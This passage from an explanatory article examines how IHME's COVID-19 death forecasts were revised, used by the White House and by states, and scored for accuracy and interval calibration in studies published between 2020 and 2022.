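IHME repeatedly revised the national total. The table combines figures from IHME's releases, an early April update reprinted by the local news site Manchester Ink Link, and an interval from *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, a story by the health news site STAT that KQED ran.

| Forecast issued in 2020 | Total US deaths | 95% interval |
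|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 |
| Early April | 93,531 | 39,966–177,866 |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431–136,401 |
| 13 April | 68,841 | 30,188–175,965 |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063–140,381 |

Part of the change came from adding examples beyond Wuhan. In its release of 5 April 2020, IHME added seven regions of Italy and Spain where daily deaths seemed to have peaked. By mid-April it was using 13 places: Wuhan, six regions of Italy, four of Spain, and two counties in Washington state. Three of the original seven regions (Tuscany, Piedmont and Castile-La Mancha) were no longer on the list, which suggests that peaks were hard to recognise at the time.

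IHME also started using mobile phone data from Google, Descartes Labs and SafeGraph to decide how much weight to give each kind of order, based on how much people's movements changed after it. In the version with Google's data, closing schools had the largest weight, 37%. But the model still counted days without orders rather than tracking how much people in each state were actually moving. IHME acknowledged in its April paper that some people had changed their behaviour before any order.

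The third change made the shape of the curve more flexible. Deaths in some places, such as New York, stayed near their peak for longer than a single bell curve could show. For places with at least 18 days of data, IHME added together 13 copies of the fitted bell curve, with peaks two days apart, and fitted the size of each copy to the data. The sum could have a flat top or a lopsided shape. But the last copy peaked only 12 days after the original and then fell just as steeply, so the forecast still ended in a rapid decline.

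The bed forecasts changed far more than the death forecasts. Between 26 March and 17 April, the expected number of deaths fell by a quarter, while the expected shortage of hospital beds at the peak fell by 86%, from 64,175 to 9,079. IHME had replaced its early ratios of patients to deaths with data from more US states. The model began as a tool for planning beds, so this was a larger failure than the changes in the death forecasts, although it got much less attention.

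The documents also show signs of haste. The April paper's conclusion gives nearly 1.6 million deaths for the United States and Europe, while the forecasts in its summary add up to about 203,000. The paper assumes that places without full closures would adopt them within three weeks, but according to the 17 April press release, the model no longer assumed any future changes in the rules.

#### IHME's replies

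In that April 2020 release, Murray said the numbers were declining because governments and individuals had reduced physical contact. He compared epidemic forecasts to economic and weather forecasts, and said they could only be as good as their data. Ruth Etzioni, an epidemiologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, had already warned STAT that people would take the lower total as proof that the government had prevented a catastrophe, when in her view the first forecasts had been shaky.

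Etzioni's point is stronger. The March forecast already assumed that every state would close and stay closed, so a lower total could mean either that people had distanced more than expected or that the first number was wrong. Murray had some evidence for the first explanation, since the phone data showed that movement in the South had fallen earlier than the model predicted. But IHME had changed its method at the same time, so the drop in the forecast doesn't measure how many deaths distancing prevented.

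Theo Vos, a professor at IHME, told STAT that the changes were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted". This was true of the national forecasts but not of every state. Every national total in the table falls inside the first interval, which was very wide.

On 29 March, IHME forecast 138 deaths in Iowa. It raised the forecast to 1,488 on 1 April and lowered it to 420 on 6 April. *Critique of the IHME Model for COVID-19 Projections* (Brown, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2020) reported that none of the three forecasts' intervals overlapped. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Murray told reporters on 6 April that he was sure IHME would be wrong in some states but expected the national figures to be accurate. Accurate national figures were of little help to governors and hospitals, who needed the state figures.

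### Who used the forecasts?

The White House was the most prominent user. On 24 March, President Trump said he wanted the country open by Easter, which fell on 12 April. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House coronavirus task force, told reporters on 29 March that her team had reviewed 12 models and then built its own estimate from reported cases. She said Murray's group had "ended up at the same numbers", according to a transcript in IHME's *Our COVID-19 forecasting model* (2020). Trump extended the distancing guidelines to the end of April, and Birx said she had used IHME's model to help persuade him.

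The University of Washington says the decision was based partly on IHME's model, and cites a Washington Post report that policies the model informed may have saved thousands of lives. The model clearly had some influence, but by Birx's account it was one of several sources, so nobody can say how much it influenced the decision.

On 31 March the White House projected between 100,000 and 240,000 deaths. FOX 35 Orlando correctly described this range as the administration's own, but Axios (2020) and STAT later attributed it to IHME, whose forecasts at the time were between about 81,000 and 94,000. The mistake made IHME's later revisions look larger than they were.

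By mid-April the administration was deciding when to reopen, and STAT reported that IHME's forecasts were influencing that decision too. The model was badly suited to it, because it assumed that states would stay closed. Murray warned on CBS on 12 April that the country would "very clearly have a rebound" if it reopened on 1 May. Five days later, though, IHME published dates on which states might begin to relax, starting with 4 May for Vermont, West Virginia, Montana and Hawaii, provided they could test widely and trace contacts. IHME chose the dates by estimating when new infections would fall below one per million people, so they depended on how quickly the epidemic would fade, the least certain part of the forecast.

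Iowa's health department asked the University of Iowa for an independent review. Brown and colleagues considered IHME's forecast of 420 deaths plausible, but far more likely to be too low than too high. IHME's website listed distancing measures in Iowa as "not implemented", while its forecast assumed full distancing until the end of May. Phone data suggested that Iowans were distancing less than people in most states. The reviewers saw advantages in a simple model that could use data from places further along in the epidemic, but they concluded that it was of limited use for setting policy because it could not estimate the effect of adding or lifting restrictions.

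Hawaii used the model for something closer to its original purpose, deciding whether to pay for extra hospital space in hotels or a convention centre. Officials had few or no epidemiologists to advise them and, according to *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling*, turned to IHME's website because they had no other guidance. Because Hawaii had recorded fewer than five deaths, IHME estimated its hospital demand with an average ratio from the seven US locations with the most cases, although the forecast looked specific to Hawaii.

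IHME stopped relying on the curve alone in early May, as states began to reopen. Dyer reported in the medical journal *BMJ* that its new forecast was 134,475 deaths by 4 August, more than twice the total IHME had published on 17 April.

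## How accurate were the forecasts?

IHME's first forecast was roughly right about when US deaths would peak in spring 2020, but it had them falling much too fast afterwards. In March, IHME predicted fewer than 10 deaths a day by the first week of June. Johns Hopkins University had counted 105,099 deaths by 1 June (AFP, *US records 743 coronavirus deaths in 24 hours*, 2020) and 109,791 by 6 June (AFP, *US records 749 virus deaths in past 24 hours*, 2020). The average over those days was 938 deaths a day, more than 90 times the forecast.

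AFP put daily deaths in mid-April at around 3,000, so they had dropped by about two thirds in seven weeks, or 28% every two weeks. Under the bell-shaped curve in IHME's model, they would have dropped by more than 99% over the same seven weeks.

The forecast totals were also too low. By 31 July the United States had recorded 153,882 deaths, according to Reuters' *U.S. coronavirus deaths rise by 1,453, biggest increase since May 27* (2020). This was nearly twice the 81,114 in the March forecast, though within its 95% interval, which had an upper limit of 162,106. The interval deserves only limited credit, because it was very wide and the toll was still near its upper limit.

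The July death toll was above the intervals in IHME's forecasts of 5 April and 17 April, but inside the two wider intervals it published in early April and on 13 April. The 17 April forecast failed fastest, because the country passed its figure of 60,308 deaths for the whole wave before the end of the month, as James, Salomon and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*.

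### How often did the intervals hold the outcome?

A national total is only one outcome, so it is weak evidence of whether IHME's intervals were the right width. In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) ran a better test. They checked whether each state's reported daily deaths fell inside the interval IHME had forecast one day ahead. Several of the same statisticians then studied New York in more detail, using forecasts up to 14 days ahead (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020, *A Case Study in Model Failure?*).

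| Period in 2020 | What they tested | Share inside IHME's 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March–2 April | Next-day deaths in each state (Marchant and colleagues) | 27%, 33%, 24% and 49% |
| 5 April–1 May | Next-day deaths in each state | 82–100% |
| 2–5 May | Next-day deaths in each state | 23–55% |
| Late March | New York deaths, 1–14 days ahead (Chin and colleagues) | 54.3% (45.7% missed) |
| 3 April–3 May | New York deaths, 1–14 days ahead | 74.0% |
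| From 4 May | New York deaths, 1–14 days ahead | 52.6% (47.4% missed) |

The early misses went in both directions. On 30 March, 47% of places reported fewer deaths than the lower end of their interval, and the next day 51% reported more than the upper end. Readers of *Hey! Let's check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, argued that the swings came from erratic daily reporting. A reader in Montana noted that the state had recorded only four deaths, so its count had probably missed the interval by just one or two.

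This is a fair defence of IHME's central forecasts, since no model can predict when a county will report its deaths, but it doesn't excuse the intervals. IHME was forecasting reported deaths, so its ranges had to allow for erratic reporting. Another reader had downloaded IHME's file and found a range of 129 to 131 deaths for one day, which leaves almost no room for that.

The intervals for the next day also contained the actual count less often than those for later days. Deaths on 1 April fell inside the intervals IHME had published three days earlier in 43% of places, but inside those published the day before in only 24%. The intervals should contain the actual count about 95% of the time, however far ahead the forecast is made. The most likely explanation is that the early intervals included uncertainty about the fitted curve but left out most of the variation in daily counts around it.

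Coverage improved in April because IHME widened the intervals. Marchant and colleagues found that the central forecasts did not get more accurate, and may have got slightly worse. Coverage was still too low to be explained by chance on eight of the 19 days they checked between 5 April and 1 May. In New York the intervals were now 300 to 2,000 daily deaths wide. Ranges this wide were of little use to a hospital, but they reflected the model's accuracy better than the March ranges had.

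IHME narrowed the intervals again when it replaced the model in early May, and far fewer of the reported death counts fell within them. (Marchant and colleagues date the change to 2 May, while IHME announced it on 4 May.) This time the errors were mostly overestimates. On 4 May, 71% of places reported fewer deaths than the lower end of their interval.

Other groups' forecasts were also inaccurate. Chin and colleagues tested four models on New York, and only 10.2% of predictions came within 10% of the death count each model was built to match. A model from Los Alamos National Laboratory had the most reliable uncertainty ranges, but its forecasts began on 16 April, too late for the main decisions. The true number of deaths was also uncertain, because five public sources gave different daily counts for the state.

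#### Intensive-care beds in New York

IHME's bed forecasts for New York were poor too. Between 25 and 31 March, it published several forecasts of how many intensive-care beds the state would be using on 1 April. All were too high, and the actual number fell outside every uncertainty interval, even though the intervals were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide.

IHME's central forecasts, which had been too high, were too low from the third week of April until early June. In late April the model projected that New York would be using no intensive-care beds by mid-May. This was the same steep projected fall that had made the death forecasts inaccurate.

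Chin and colleagues suggest that inflated bed forecasts contributed to deaths in New York's nursing homes. Under a state directive of 25 March, hospitals discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes because officials expected to run out of beds. More than 5,800 people died in the state's nursing homes. The link to IHME is an inference, and the timing weakens it, since New York issued the directive a day before IHME published its national forecasts. IHME's forecasts could have encouraged officials to keep the policy, but other forecasts of overwhelmed hospitals were circulating too. The two totals also don't show how many of the deaths the discharges caused.

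### Does the distancing assumption excuse the errors?

In *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, the philosopher Andrew Schroeder (2021) defends the April model. He argues that critics mistook a conditional projection, which describes what will happen if certain assumptions hold, for a forecast of what will happen. IHME's main assumption was that the whole country would keep strict distancing measures until the end of May. Since much of the country never did, he argues, the higher death toll can't prove the projection wrong.

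Good evidence supports this reading. IHME wrote in the heading on its website that the projections assumed full social distancing through May 2020, and it framed the question the same way in its paper. IHME also never argued that every state would close, which it would have needed to do if it were making a forecast. Schroeder thinks 60,000 deaths was a reasonable figure for a country that did close. Germany, with about a quarter of the US population, had 9,000 deaths in its first wave, equivalent to about 36,000 in a country the size of the US.

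He also explains that a governor who is still choosing a policy might prefer a conditional projection, because a forecast of deaths in California depends on an assumption about what the governor will do and so is of little help in deciding. A hospital manager buying ventilators needs a forecast, because the hospital will have to treat the patients who arrive even if the state should have chosen a different policy.

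But IHME had built the model for hospital managers, and its staff called the results forecasts. Murray defended the work by saying, "We were willing to make a forecast", and said he was surprised that most states had not closed, as the model had assumed they would. Schroeder reports these statements himself and accepts that IHME could have explained the model better. He was a visiting fellow at IHME in 2010 and has since published with Murray, although he says he had no contact with anyone there during the pandemic.

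Schroeder's defence is strongest for the summer. States began lifting restrictions in May, so some of the deaths in June and July came from infections that the model's assumptions had ruled out. In his view, the July toll is therefore not a fair test of the totals forecast in April or their intervals.

The assumption about distancing doesn't excuse short-range errors, such as next-day intervals that missed the actual death counts in most states. People who died on 31 March had caught the virus well before IHME made its forecast on 30 March, so no decision about distancing that day could have changed the next day's deaths.

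That defense doesn't excuse the error in the 17 April forecast either. By then IHME had stopped assuming that states would add restrictions, and most people who died in the rest of the month were already infected. The country's death toll still passed the forecast total for the entire wave within two weeks.

Schroeder estimates that, if the model was accurate, weak distancing caused roughly 47,000 American deaths by the end of May, the difference between the actual toll of about 107,000 and the projected 60,000. The model's accuracy is doubtful, because the rapid fall in its projection came largely from the shape of the curve it used.

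### The transmission models of May 2020

*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how IHME replaced the curve in two steps. On 4 May, IHME kept the fitted curve as a first stage and added an SEIR model as a second. On 29 May, it replaced the curve with a spline, a flexible line made of joined pieces, to relate cumulative deaths to cumulative cases. The SEIR stage stayed the same.

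IHME's slides of August 2020 set out the equations. The central one, with simpler letters, is

new infections per day = *b*(*t*) × *S* × (*I*₁ + *I*₂)^*a* / *N*.

*S* is the number of people who can still catch the virus, *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the numbers in two successive infectious stages, and *N* is the population. The exponent *a* adjusts how quickly infections rise as more people become infectious. The transmission rate *b*(*t*) changes daily. IHME projected it from people's movements, mask use, testing and pneumonia's usual seasonal pattern, then used it in the equations to calculate infections. It calculated deaths from those infections using the share of infected people who die.

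Forecast deaths therefore no longer had to fall as fast as they had risen. If people moved about more, *b*(*t*) went up and the model could produce a second wave. In *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, Reiner, Barber and colleagues (2020) say that simple statistical models had been enough in the first months, and that IHME needed a transmission model once states began to reopen. Their first claim is too favorable to the old model, which had forecast poorly in March and April.

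The new national forecasts were much better. IHME's release of 4 May 2020 forecast 134,475 deaths by 4 August, with an interval from 95,092 to 242,890. Another release that month raised the forecast to 147,040, with an interval from 113,182 to 226,971. The toll was nearly 155,000 at the start of August, according to KFF Health News' *Deaths Rose 20% In July With 25,000 American Lives Lost*. The two forecasts were about 13% and 5% too low, and the outcome was well inside both intervals. However, the same model's next-day intervals for the states were far too narrow.

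IHME could now also compare policies, which it could not do with the curve. In the autumn, Reiner and colleagues estimated that near-universal mask use would save 129,574 lives by the end of February 2021, with an interval from 85,284 to 170,867. Schroeder welcomed such comparisons as what policymakers needed. They are very hard to check, however, because no one can observe how many people would have died under a different policy. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a model can forecast deaths well and still be wrong about a policy's effect.

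### IHME's own comparison

In the August slides, IHME staff reported that their model had the lowest median error, 13%, of six models at six weeks. Friedman and colleagues, most of them at IHME, later published a fuller comparison. They screened 386 models and kept the seven that covered at least five countries and had public, dated archives of past forecasts. The five-country requirement excluded many strong models that covered only the United States.

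For each place, they compared the forecast of cumulative deaths with the number eventually reported:

percentage error = 100 × |reported deaths − forecast deaths| / reported deaths.

For forecasts made in October 2020, IHME's median error was 9.4% at six weeks and 24.6% at twelve, meaning that half of its errors were larger and half were smaller. A University of Southern California (USC) model had slightly lower median errors, 6.9% and 23.7%. The worst model at twelve weeks had a median error of 36.4%.

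These are good results for a period that included the start of a large winter wave, which several models missed because they did not account for seasonality. But percentage errors in cumulative deaths can look small because the total includes everyone who died before the forecast. Suppose a country has had 200,000 deaths, and a forecaster predicts 10,000 more over six weeks, but 20,000 occur. The forecast missed half of the new deaths, yet the error in the cumulative total is under 5%.

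Friedman and colleagues also shifted every forecast to match the reported death toll on its release date. This was fair to groups that used different death counts, but it meant every forecast started with zero error. They measured errors in cumulative deaths partly because commentators had discussed that measure most, and they published errors in weekly deaths in a supplement. Their main comparison did not test whether the models' uncertainty intervals were the right width.

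### The Forecast Hub's comparison

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts, used a harder test. Every week it collected forecasts from dozens of teams before anyone knew the outcomes. It asked them to predict what would actually happen, allowing for possible changes in policy, although most teams still made assumptions about policy. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on weekly deaths in the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from late April 2020 to October 2021.

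Their main measure was the weighted interval score, which rewards a forecaster for narrow intervals and penalises outcomes that fall outside them. For a single interval, the score is

width + (2/*m*) × distance from the interval to the outcome,

where *m* is the share of outcomes the interval is supposed to miss and the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. Lower scores are better. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives a 50% interval of 40 to 60 deaths, and 30 people die. The width is 20 and the penalty is 4 × 10 = 40, so the score is 60.

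A bolder forecaster who had said 48 to 52 would have scored 76, which is 4 for the width of the range plus 4 for each of the 18 deaths outside it. If 50 people had died, though, the bolder forecaster would have scored 4 and the cautious one 20. For a 95% interval, each death outside the range adds 40 points instead of 4. The full score is a weighted average of the scores for 11 intervals of different widths and the error of the central forecast.

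Cramer and colleagues compared each model with a naive baseline, which assumed that each of the next few weeks would have as many deaths as the most recent week. The table shows the results for IHME and four other models.

| Model | Score compared with the baseline | Share inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble, which combined all eligible models | 39% lower | 90% |
| University of Massachusetts | 37% lower | 93% |
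| USC | 25% lower | 52% |
| IHME | 21% lower | 59% |
| Naive baseline | – | 88% |

IHME's overall score was respectable. It ranked twelfth of the 28 models, ten of which, including the baseline itself, did no better than the baseline. But its intervals were far too narrow. They missed 41% of outcomes when they should have missed 5%, and only five models missed more often. The naive baseline gave a more dependable range for a state's deaths in the next month.

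How accurate a model appeared could depend heavily on the test. The USC model had the lowest errors in IHME's comparison, which covered only central forecasts, but in the Hub study its prediction intervals contained even fewer of the actual outcomes than IHME's did.

The Hub study has its own conflicts of interest. Murray and six of his IHME colleagues are among its authors, along with members of the other teams whose forecasts it scored. The University of Massachusetts group that helped lead the study also built the winning ensemble. These conflicts matter less than they otherwise would because every team submitted its forecasts in advance, and the forecasts and scoring code are public. A more important limit is that the study begins in late April 2020, so it leaves out IHME's most influential forecasts, and nearly all the IHME forecasts it scored came from the later transmission models.

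### The end of the forecasts

IHME paused its COVID-19 modelling in December 2022, after a final round of results that included its *COVID-19 Results Briefing* (2022) for the United States. IHME gave no reason in its notice of the pause.

The work had been getting harder. In September 2022 Murray called it "a more brittle analysis", because the results now depended heavily on how fast immunity faded and how well infection with one variant protected against the next. The data were also getting worse. In some northern countries, official counts included fewer than 2% of infections, and many hospital patients who tested positive had been admitted for something else. These problems may have contributed to the decision, but IHME did not say so. In March 2023 it published one more set of scenarios, which ran to the end of June (IHME's *Key points from the new COVID-19 trajectory forecast*, 2023).
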